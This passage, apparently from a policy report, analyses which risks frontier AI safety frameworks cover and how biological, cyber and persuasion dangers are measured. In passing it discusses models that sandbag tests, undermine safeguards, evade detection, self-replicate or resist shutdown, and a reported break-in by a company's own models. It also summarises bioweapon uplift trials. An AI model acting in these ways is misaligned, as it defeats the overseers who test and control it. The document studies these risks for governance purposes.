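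Leverage also gives no reason to put weapons ahead of loss of control. A developer can't choose who becomes a terrorist, but it trains its own model, decides which tools the model may use, and can shut the model down, at least while its controls work. It also has leverage over manipulation in its chatbot's own conversations, because there is no platform between the model and the person it affects. Amodei takes "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that models can already have a powerful psychological influence in such conversations. Leverage is therefore a reason to give lower priority to propaganda that people generate with a model and spread elsewhere, but not to manipulation in general.

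Developers have leverage over cyber misuse, but it is harder to use. An attacker who relies on a company's hosted model has to go through its systems. But attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws in a program, so refusing every request to find them would also deny help to defenders. A hospital's security team and a criminal may send the same request, so vetting customers suits cyber better than blanket refusal. Karnofsky suggests that if a model crosses a cyber threshold, the developer should study how much it helps each side before releasing it widely.

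### Promises that outsiders can check

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea behind safety frameworks in 2023. He calls their central promise an "if-then commitment". If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, delaying the model if necessary until they are. He sees this as an appealing compromise because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon too, and people who doubt the capabilities will ever arrive can expect the company to do little more than some testing.

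But the promise means little if only the company can tell whether the condition has been met. A developer that promised to stop when its model became "too manipulative" could always conclude that the model had not reached that point, and nobody outside could prove otherwise. A defender can therefore see OpenAI's requirement that a tracked risk be measurable as a condition of accountability. The company may have focused on measurable risks so that other people could check its findings.

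Karnofsky has a similar requirement for "tripwires", his term for capability thresholds. The description of a tripwire must be clear enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test of the relevant ability that a developer could in principle run and use for key decisions. For a basic biological or chemical weapon, he imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. In the limit eval, the model would guide amateurs through safe laboratory work of comparable difficulty.

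Such a test is slow and expensive, but once staff have written it down, they can design cheaper tests based on it. They can test for any skill the full task requires, because a model that lacks that skill should fail the full task too. Karnofsky complained in 2024 that companies' thresholds used phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which left a lot of room for interpretation once models started passing the easy tests.

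Karnofsky's own list includes persuasion, which is a problem for those who would put weapons and cyber misuse first. His tripwire is an AI that dramatically increases the cost-effectiveness of professional persuasion, measured, for example, by votes changed per dollar. To test for it, experts would design the best AI-based campaign they could. Researchers would then randomly assign volunteers to that campaign or to traditional methods, and compare how many changed their minds and at what cost. They could also compare the results with existing research on the effects of television advertisements and canvassing.

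Karnofsky's persuasion test is in one respect better than the test for biology, because researchers can try real persuasion on volunteers but can't ask them to make a real plague. The results would still be imperfect, since people don't always vote the way they tell researchers they will. Karnofsky also found it difficult to say how much damage a manipulated election does, but a company can write a threshold and be held to it without knowing exactly how severe the harm would be. If his test is workable, the need for accountability can't justify leaving persuasion out.

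A company can also make checkable promises about a danger it can't measure well. It could promise to let an outside team examine every new model for signs of deception, or to report each case in which a model gets around its restrictions. Outsiders could verify that the company kept such a promise without agreeing on how likely a disaster was. This kind of promise is much stronger than none, but weaker than a promise to stop at a threshold, because the company could carry out every step and release the model anyway.

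Even a clear threshold may not bind a company tightly. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* reports that in June 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all allowed themselves to change their safeguards if rivals did not adopt comparable ones, though OpenAI and Anthropic said they would remain more protective than the rival. Karnofsky had himself suggested escape clauses for early voluntary commitments, and he thought the system would eventually need outside auditors and regulation.

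The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines what conditions for a pause people might reasonably have written in 2020, such as a model that appeared to deceive people or to have the wrong aims. According to the post, models have now met, or nearly met, every condition on its list, and it argues that companies should pause. Conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, and no company had promised to stop at these. But the example makes it plausible that companies would find a way to continue even after a condition had clearly been met.

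Cyber fits the commitment argument at least as well as biology does. Karnofsky's limit eval would give cyber experts a model and challenge them to break into the systems of consenting organisations, much as companies already hire penetration testers. Because the experts would attack real systems, the test would rely less on stand-ins for the real danger than a laboratory exercise with a harmless microbe would. How well the existing tests and uplift trials perform is a separate matter.

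### What the frameworks leave to others

A framework is only one part of what a company does about safety. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny for the most severe risks, on top of broader risk policies. It compares this to nuclear energy and finance, which separate ordinary risks from those that need exceptional precautions. On this view, a company can leave a risk out of its framework and still take it seriously. After OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, for example, it still restricted the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying.

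There is a practical case for this division of work. Threshold testing and the option to halt are useful when the harm would be sudden. Against a steady flow of scams or political spam, a team that monitors for abuse every day and closes accounts will probably do more good than a test before release. The team can also change its methods in a week, whereas thresholds revised that often would hardly constrain the company.

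Critics will answer, as Andrew Maynard did, that work outside the framework is discretionary. Karnofsky's discussion of persuasion suggests a more specific problem. In 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic banned political persuasion in their usage policies. If models became extremely persuasive, a ban would stop people who follow the rules and leave the models to those who break them or steal the weights. Karnofsky thinks this could systematically affect elections, and that in some cases it might be better to let everyone use the model for persuasion. A company would need to know how persuasive its model was before choosing between these policies, so someone would have to run the kind of test that a framework would have required.

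The division of labour also doesn't work for loss of control, because usage policies are rules for customers and can't do much about a model that acts against its developer's wishes during testing. OpenAI partly recognised this in 2025 by creating "research categories" for risks that did not yet meet its criteria for tracked categories. They include long-range autonomy, models that deliberately underperform on tests, and models that undermine safeguards. OpenAI said it was developing threat models and evaluations for these risks, but it required safeguards before release only for the tracked categories.

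For cyber, this argument may favour the critics. Police, software companies and a large security industry already deal with cybercrime, and developers can ban abusive accounts under their ordinary policies. If developers can drop a risk from their frameworks whenever other institutions are managing it, routine hacking and fraud are good candidates. The case for keeping attacks that could disable a country's power or water supply is stronger. Biology is different because other institutions leave larger gaps there, including one that the developers themselves have asked Congress to close.

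### How much agreement there is

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that "consensus is emerging" around three domains for safety frameworks: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour. The last includes models that act against human intentions and models that automate AI research. The Forum was describing its own members' policies, and the consensus was loose. Each policy covered at least two of the three domains, but Meta's leaves out autonomy.

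Agreement among these companies is only modest evidence that they are right, because they did not reach their views independently. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR published the first documents in late 2023, and companies that came later could read them and talk to the people who wrote them. But if the companies cared only about measurability, one would not expect their list to include autonomous behaviour, which the Forum says is entirely novel and lacks established assessment frameworks.

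The Forum also defends the choice on the grounds that people in different countries generally recognise these dangers and that international laws already cover some of them. Almost every government opposes bioterrorism, but governments disagree a good deal about which political messages count as manipulation, and a private company may reasonably hesitate to decide that for all of them. This is a respectable argument for caution in judging what counts as manipulation, but it has little bearing on loss of control, which no government wants.

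Officials have also seen vivid demonstrations of the biological danger. RAND recounts that Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes to a briefing for US government officials in 2023. They held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. He said that a chatbot had given him the recipe and suggested weather conditions and targets. Assembling the ingredients properly is the hard part for a novice, though, and the test tubes couldn't show whether a chatbot would get someone through it. A gradual loss of trust would be hard to demonstrate as vividly.

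The most prominent recent sign of agreement is a letter of 4 June 2026 from the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, among many others. Semafor described it as a call for laws to prevent people from using AI to create bioweapons, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, as a request for safeguards against a threat that the companies' own technology had helped create. The letter itself, which appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), is narrower. The signatories ask Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that produce it, to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records so that investigators can trace an attack, but they ask for no new rules on AI models.

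They are also fairly careful about the evidence. They write that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields, but that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". They also say that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, which helps explain why the signatories range from DNA manufacturers and former national security officials to Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*.

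The gap they want to close is real. According to Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design*, suppliers were screening orders only voluntarily, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill in February to make screening compulsory. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports compulsory screening as a complement to safeguards on models. If each measure stopped nine attackers in ten and they failed independently, only one in a hundred would get past both.

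A defender can cite the letter as evidence that people with very different views take engineered pathogens seriously, though critics can reply that the AI companies were asking for rules that would fall mainly on another industry. Several firms in that industry also signed. The letter also weakens the claim that AI developers are uniquely well placed to prevent a biological attack, since an attacker may need to buy DNA whichever model gives the advice. If screening of DNA orders became compulsory and worked well, each additional safeguard on a model would probably prevent fewer deaths than it does now. None of this applies to cyberattacks, which the signatories don't mention and which don't require buying DNA.

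## Whether measurability explains which risks were let in and left out

OpenAI's own rules are the most direct evidence that developers choose the risks they can measure. Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked a danger in its *Preparedness Framework* only if it meets five conditions, one of which is that it can be measured. Biological and cyber misuse had already been on the company's list for sixteen months by then, so the rule can't explain why they were included, though it may explain why other risks are still left out.

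### OpenAI's five conditions

To become a tracked category, a risk has to meet every condition that OpenAI set out:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from a frontier model to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's severity floor.
- Net new: with the tools of 2021, nobody could have caused the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
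- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to put it right.

A risk can meet the measurability condition before OpenAI has a test for it, as long as staff could construct one. But the test has to track the harm itself, so a model's marks in a virology exam would not be enough if they were a poor guide to who could make a weapon. The "net new" condition also leaves room for judgement. Criminals ran scams long before 2021, but they could not have held a million separate conversations with victims for a few thousand dollars, so a fraud of that kind would arguably count as new.

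A risk must meet all five conditions, so one that can't be measured is excluded. Measurability alone isn't enough for inclusion, though, because a minor harm with an excellent test still fails on severity. This supports the critics only in part. But the measurability condition applies regardless of a risk's size. If OpenAI can't construct a test, a danger that might kill ten million people is excluded, just as one that might kill ten thousand would be.

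A risk that fails only the measurability criterion can become a "research category", which commits OpenAI to studying it and to publishing summaries where feasible. OpenAI sets no deadline for this work, and usually no level of ability at which it must hold a model back. Some of the responses OpenAI sketches for these categories take effect only through a tracked category. For example, the case for a model's safeguards has to allow for any tendency to undermine them that OpenAI has discovered, but only if the model has reached High in biology, cyber or self-improvement.

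Nuclear weapons come closest to being a risk left out only because it couldn't be measured. OpenAI tracked them in 2023 and moved them to the research list in 2025, though a nuclear explosion would obviously be severe enough to qualify. OpenAI's reasons for the move were secrecy, which affects measurement, and the physical barriers to building a bomb, which affect plausibility. It didn't specify which condition nuclear weapons had failed, so measurability may not have decided even this case.

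Measurability seems to have mattered less at the start. OpenAI (2023) presented its first four categories (cyber, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy) as the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. It chose them before settling how to measure them, calling its thresholds speculative and deferring the details of the tests. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", which nobody can test for in advance. Testing did influence how OpenAI divided the risks, because it wanted specialists in each field to build the evaluations.

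In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that by 2025 the framework no longer included its explicit commitment on unknown unknowns. His main objection to the new version was that it covered only specific, named and measurable risks. If he is right, measurability began to influence the choice of risks between the two versions, after biology and cyber had already been included.

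### Nine risks and two explanations

These conditions bind only OpenAI, although it drew on Meta's framework in writing them. A wider check is whether the risks with good tests are the ones that developers generally include. The counts in the table come from METR's December 2025 survey of twelve policies. The two middle columns are rough judgements, and others might reasonably change some of them.

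| Risk | Does an accepted test exist? | Can it clear the severity floor? | Is it in the frameworks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, mostly proxy tests | Yes | Nearly all |
| Chemical weapons | Partly; OpenAI relies on its biological tests | Perhaps | Most |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Not outside classified settings | Nuclear yes; radiological doubtful | Often, under "CBRN"; Meta omits them and OpenAI only researches them |
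| Cyber misuse | Yes | Only the worst attacks | Nearly all |
| Harmful manipulation | For persuasion in conversation; not for whole campaigns | Disputed | Two of twelve; since May 2026 also OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| Automated AI research | Partly | Yes, by way of other dangers | Six of twelve |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | Three of twelve, or five counting autonomy |
| Fraud | Yes | Only as a total of many small losses | Not a main category for the large developers |
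| Bias | Yes, of uneven quality | Not in any single event | Not a main category for the large developers |

If measurability alone decided which risks the frameworks cover, they would include biology, cyber, fraud and bias, and would leave out nuclear weapons and loss of control. That prediction is clearly wrong about fraud and bias, which are left out even though they can be measured. Security teams routinely send staff fake phishing messages and count the clicks, and a developer could compare a model's messages with human ones in the same way. OpenAI mentions its work on preventing bias in the same document that leaves bias out of the tracked categories. The prediction is also wrong about loss of control. Five of the six large developers name it or some form of autonomy, although nobody has an accepted test of whether a model would turn against its developer.

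If developers chose risks by severity alone, their frameworks would cover biological risks, nuclear weapons, loss of control and the worst cyberattacks, and would leave out fraud and bias. They do leave out fraud and bias, which fits if severity means the harm from a single disaster rather than the yearly total. But severity alone doesn't explain why OpenAI and Meta leave out nuclear weapons, or why seven policies mention neither loss of control nor autonomy.

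Severity and measurability together explain the choice of risks better than either does alone. Among the risks that could cause a catastrophe, biology and cyber have accepted tests and appear in ten or eleven of the twelve policies. Automated AI research and loss of control have weaker tests or none. Automated AI research appears in six policies, and loss of control in three to five. Developers seem to consider a risk only if it is severe, and a severe risk that is hard to test is then perhaps half as likely, or less, to be included as one that is easy to test.

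Nine risks are a small sample for this conclusion, and they differ in ways other than measurability. Companies that adopted biological thresholds then needed biological tests, so the tests may exist partly because the risk was included. The severe risks without good tests are also the ones whose reality people dispute most. A company that doesn't believe an AI takeover is a real risk will leave it out even if good tests become available.

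Changes in a single company's list are more informative, because the company's general outlook probably changes less than the list does. In 2025 OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown) to the research list, saying that the threat models for it were not yet mature enough. OpenAI did this just as a test for replication appeared. Mowshowitz thought the move clearly wrong, and pointed to a report from that same week that a new benchmark, RepliBench, showed models getting close to replicating themselves.

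The self-improvement thresholds are difficult to test before release. A model reaches High when its effect, compared with 2024, equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of Critical is that the company produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and keeps this up for several months. Mowshowitz calculated that at least three generations would pass before anyone could confirm this. OpenAI also has an earlier indicator, a superhuman research agent, but it doesn't seem to have kept the category because it was easy to measure.

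OpenAI has also begun to write rules about misalignment without waiting for a good measure of it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI acknowledged that making such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, but it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

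According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI described its tighter safety practices as more than a response to the Hugging Face breach. But an actual break-in by a company's own models is strong evidence of danger, and it can be recognised without a benchmark.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Persuasion is the best single case for testing the critics' claim, because OpenAI put it on the list, took it off and later restored it under another name. In 2023 the company reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could supply it at almost no cost. It therefore defined four levels by the kind of human persuasion that a model could match:

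- Low: a low-quality article.
- Medium: an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person. OpenAI thought this would help biased journalists, election campaigns and ordinary scammers.
- High: a "country-wide change agent", someone able to affect a national election.
- Critical: content that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

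In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release. OpenAI must therefore have had some way of assessing it, whether or not it was a good one.

OpenAI gave several reasons for leaving persuasion out of its framework, but did not mention the lack of a test. It pointed to its usage policies and misuse investigations, and argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as standards and state laws for tracing where AI-generated content came from. It also judged that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm.

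OpenAI also left persuasion off its research list, which includes nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform on tests. If measurement had been the only obstacle, persuasion should have gone onto that list. Its absence fits OpenAI's statement that the harm wasn't severe enough.

Some evidence points the other way. An unnamed AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release. He also found it more amorphous and ambivalent than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with it. People inside OpenAI may well have thought the same, but his comment shows only that the measurement argument could be made.

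Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation in OpenAI's rules, the condition that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the purpose of the condition but objected that persuasion can prevent its own remedy, because people whom a model has misled may see nothing to correct and may resist anyone who tries. He also doubted that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level, because such a model might persuade people that it was not dangerous.

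Other critics had different concerns. Courtney Radsch, a researcher who works on AI ethics at several policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be especially dangerous in authoritarian states and to children and people with little understanding of AI. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document but complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

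Etzioni's suspicion suggests that a working test would have given OpenAI a reason to drop the persuasion category, which is almost the opposite of the streetlight effect. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not have sold a model that scored High on persuasion until it brought the score down. The 2025 version allows a High model if its safeguards are good enough, but safeguards against persuasion are awkward because persuasive writing is part of what customers pay for. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a general trend of companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them. No public document shows that OpenAI had this motive.

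### How the law brought it back

After OpenAI dropped persuasion, the European Union's final code of practice named harmful manipulation as one of its four systemic risks. The EU had seemed to be moving the same way as OpenAI at the time of OpenAI's decision, when some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the code had made tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

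California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has a narrower list. It covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, models that evade the control of their developer or user, and cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion or theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Manipulation is not on the list, so the European code is more likely the reason it returned.

OpenAI restored persuasion as a risk in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is far higher, at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. OpenAI did not restore persuasion to that framework, so it has not conceded that the risk meets its own standard.

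Measurement does appear among OpenAI's reasons in 2026. The company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand, particularly against influence operations. It sets out three tiers of ability for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but none for manipulation.

This fits the idea that a risk without a good test can be listed but can't be given a threshold. Loss of control is a counterexample. Its second tier includes the ability to evade detection reliably across many kinds of evaluation, which is extremely hard to test for. OpenAI wrote the tier anyway and labelled most of the scheme exploratory, and it could have done the same for manipulation.

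When Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, it did write a threshold, which it calls a Critical Capability Level. The EU had published the final code two months earlier, so this may also have been a response to the law. But OpenAI faced the same code, had access to much the same research, and didn't write a threshold, so the state of measurement can't have determined both companies' decisions.

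### A test against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, the ability that OpenAI stopped tracking. They involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, registered its plans before collecting data.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a text conversation with either an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, without saying which it was. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards people rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by the arguments.

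Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion 4.7 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 8.2 points more than they did. The researchers also held a tournament among 1,154 people and invited about the top tenth to compete. AI beat this group by 5.6 points. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

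The second experiment looked for ways to close the gap. Forty-three debaters returned for coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to about 50 words, down from nearly 300. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of false claims had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had lied.

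AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points on political opinions. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with participants in the opinion experiments, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

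These experiments began six months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, so the company could not have consulted the results. But random assignment and before-and-after questions are standard methods, and OpenAI's condition requires only that staff could construct a test. The study took about seven months, which is too slow for every release, but OpenAI already accepts occasional laboratory studies as evidence on biology. It could run persuasion trials just as rarely and use faster tests in between.

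The results also show a fault in the 2023 scale. Current models clearly exceed the Medium level, since they beat typical people in conversation by a wide margin. It is unclear whether they reach High, because a champion debater is not a "country-wide change agent" and OpenAI never specified how to recognise one. OpenAI could have fixed this by defining High more precisely, for example as outperforming professional canvassers, and then running the comparison.

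OpenAI's condition also requires that a test track severe harm, which is harder to meet, and here the study gives the company some support. A charity appeal is persuasion but hardly manipulation, and a 14-minute conversation with a paid volunteer is far less serious than a stolen election. The fading of the effect suggests that one conversation does little lasting damage, although the researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would add up. Cost, however, is evidence against the company's position. At the £140 an hour that the researchers paid canvassers, a million such conversations would take about £33 million in wages. A campaign using a model would need almost none of that labour, though it would still have to find a million people willing to talk.

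So the lack of a test is probably not why OpenAI dropped persuasion. It had been assessing models' ability to persuade, it gave other reasons for stopping, and outside researchers soon measured the ability well. Nobody has yet shown how a given score translates into deaths or a changed election result. A developer could describe that gap as a measurement problem or as a doubt about severity, and OpenAI described it as a doubt about severity in 2025.

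## How well biological, chemical and cyber risks are measured

Tests of biological risk, like tests of persuasion, leave much the same gap between scores and real harm. Models now beat experts on many written biology tests, but in the only large laboratory trial so far, beginners who used a model were no more likely to finish the work than beginners who didn't. Cyber tests come closer to measuring real harm, because a model that breaks into a computer during a test has done what people are worried about.

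### What a written test can rule out

The simplest tests are sets of questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, many of them about hazardous knowledge at roughly textbook level. LAB-Bench covers the ordinary work of a biology researcher, such as interpreting figures and planning experiments. In one part, a model has to spot errors planted in published protocols. That task seems a weak guide to danger, since an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

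Ho and Berg (2025) raise that objection in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers' biology tests for the research group Epoch AI. They thought a third test, the Virology Capabilities Test, was much more informative. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, wrote its 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong, and tried to make the answers impossible to find online. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones and no others. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would therefore get a seven-statement question right only about 21% of the time. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, recent models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams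 of top virologists.

OpenAI's caution about high scores on proxy tests applies here too, because a model that can answer such questions may still be a poor coach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of new models could coach a beginner and 99% of those pass the test. If only 5% of the harmless models also pass, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 69%. If 80% of them pass, the probability rises only to 12%. Even then, a fail would be very reassuring because it would cut the probability to about 0.6%, but the best models no longer fail.

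Ho and Berg found that most of the published biology tests had reached this stage by mid-2025, though the virology test had not. A little over a year later, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at RAND were slightly more hopeful in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Many of the questions were no longer informative, because a question that every model gets right can't distinguish between models. A harder group still could, so the remaining tests are useful. Their results aren't comforting, though, because recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk.

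Outsiders know very little about the tests that developers write for themselves. Ho and Berg cite Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a bioweapon. People using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that score, or 125%, but didn't specify whether scores could exceed 100%. Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed marking scheme might help an attacker, but the range of possible scores would hardly do so. Ho and Berg also counted ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but found no information about any from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

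### Experts and the first trials

Developers also hire specialists to try to get dangerous help from a model, a practice called red-teaming. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot that gave him steps in a hypothetical attack that he hadn't asked about. He told the New York Times that he found its "deviousness and cunning" chilling, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

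An expert like Relman can judge the quality of unexpected advice, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. But he already knows what to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. A beginner might never reach the dangerous part of the conversation, or might spend weeks following a wrong answer. Red-teaming also doesn't show how much of the same help a person could have found without the model, so it can't measure uplift.

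Measuring uplift requires a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four early studies. In the first, from 2023, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. Its conclusion was alarming, but it had no comparison group. RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, each compared people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but didn't publish enough detail for others to judge it.

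Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain from an attacker's intention to the release of an agent, because the early studies covered only information and planning. Their conclusion was fair for the models of the time, but the best models have improved greatly since. A study of 45 or 100 people can also easily miss a modest effect. Several of the authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which develop models.

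Stephen Casper is an author of both this paper and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which warned lawmakers against waiting for strong evidence. The two positions are compatible, because waiting for better evidence can be a mistake even when the existing evidence for a danger is weak.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* answers criticism of this kind. It ranks theoretical arguments as the weakest evidence, followed by tests on a computer, laboratory trials and, as the strongest, actual attacks or near misses. It compares computer tests to experiments on cells in drug development, which are less convincing than a clinical trial but cheap enough to repeat. SecureBio wants laboratory trials to establish which test scores predict how much a model actually helps people, so that developers can use those scores as a quick indicator for each new model.

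SecureBio concedes that these tests have many faults. Answers can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. A determined user may get more out of a model than the testers did. A developer could suppress its model's score while the underlying ability kept growing. SecureBio also accepts that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. Its main defence is that a low score can help rule out a danger if the testers have tried hard to draw out what the model can do. SecureBio has a stake because it makes such tests, but the claim is modest and seems right. It is less useful now that the best models rarely get low scores.

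### Why Anthropic acted without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 could do this. It called the step "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had stayed below even Anthropic's most conservative biological thresholds. Opus 4's results, including notable uplift in the acquisition trial, were too strong for Anthropic to give the same assurance. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Google also added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out the danger.

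Ho and Berg thought the existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified. Both views make sense because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. Guarding a harmless model uses computing time and annoys some biologists whose legitimate questions the model refuses, while failing to guard a dangerous one could lead to many deaths.

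This decision doesn't fit very well with the charge that developers focus on the risks they can measure, because Anthropic took precautions on biology when its measurements stopped being good enough. Two months earlier, though, its framework had made no commitment on persuasion because the company didn't yet understand that ability well enough.

One explanation is that Anthropic considered a mistake about a pandemic far worse than one about persuasion. Another is that biology already had a threshold and a set of tests that earlier models had failed, so Anthropic had to respond once the tests could no longer show that a model was below the threshold. Persuasion had no threshold that would require a response. If the second explanation is right, the critics have a case, but a narrower one than the streetlight comparison suggests. The biology tests only had to be good enough to clear the early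 models, even if they measured the danger poorly.

### Beginners at a computer

Two trials published in February 2026 compared beginners who had a model with beginners who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) used eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and the percentage of correct answers was about three and a half times as high.

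On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 28%, beginners with only the internet scored 5%, and experts without models scored 22%. The comparison with experts slightly favors the beginners, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written tests also had only ten participants.

Models working alone often did better than beginners using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, while beginners with models scored 25%. Some beginners evidently didn't know how to get the best answer from a model, or didn't trust the answer when they got it. Safeguards seem to have done little to stop participants, since about 90% of those with models gave no sign of having trouble getting past them.

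Models failed to help on only one set of problems, a virus-design exercise. Beginners with only the internet scored 58%, and those with models scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, much of a model's benefit comes from finding the right material, and a person who already has it gains less.

### Beginners in a laboratory

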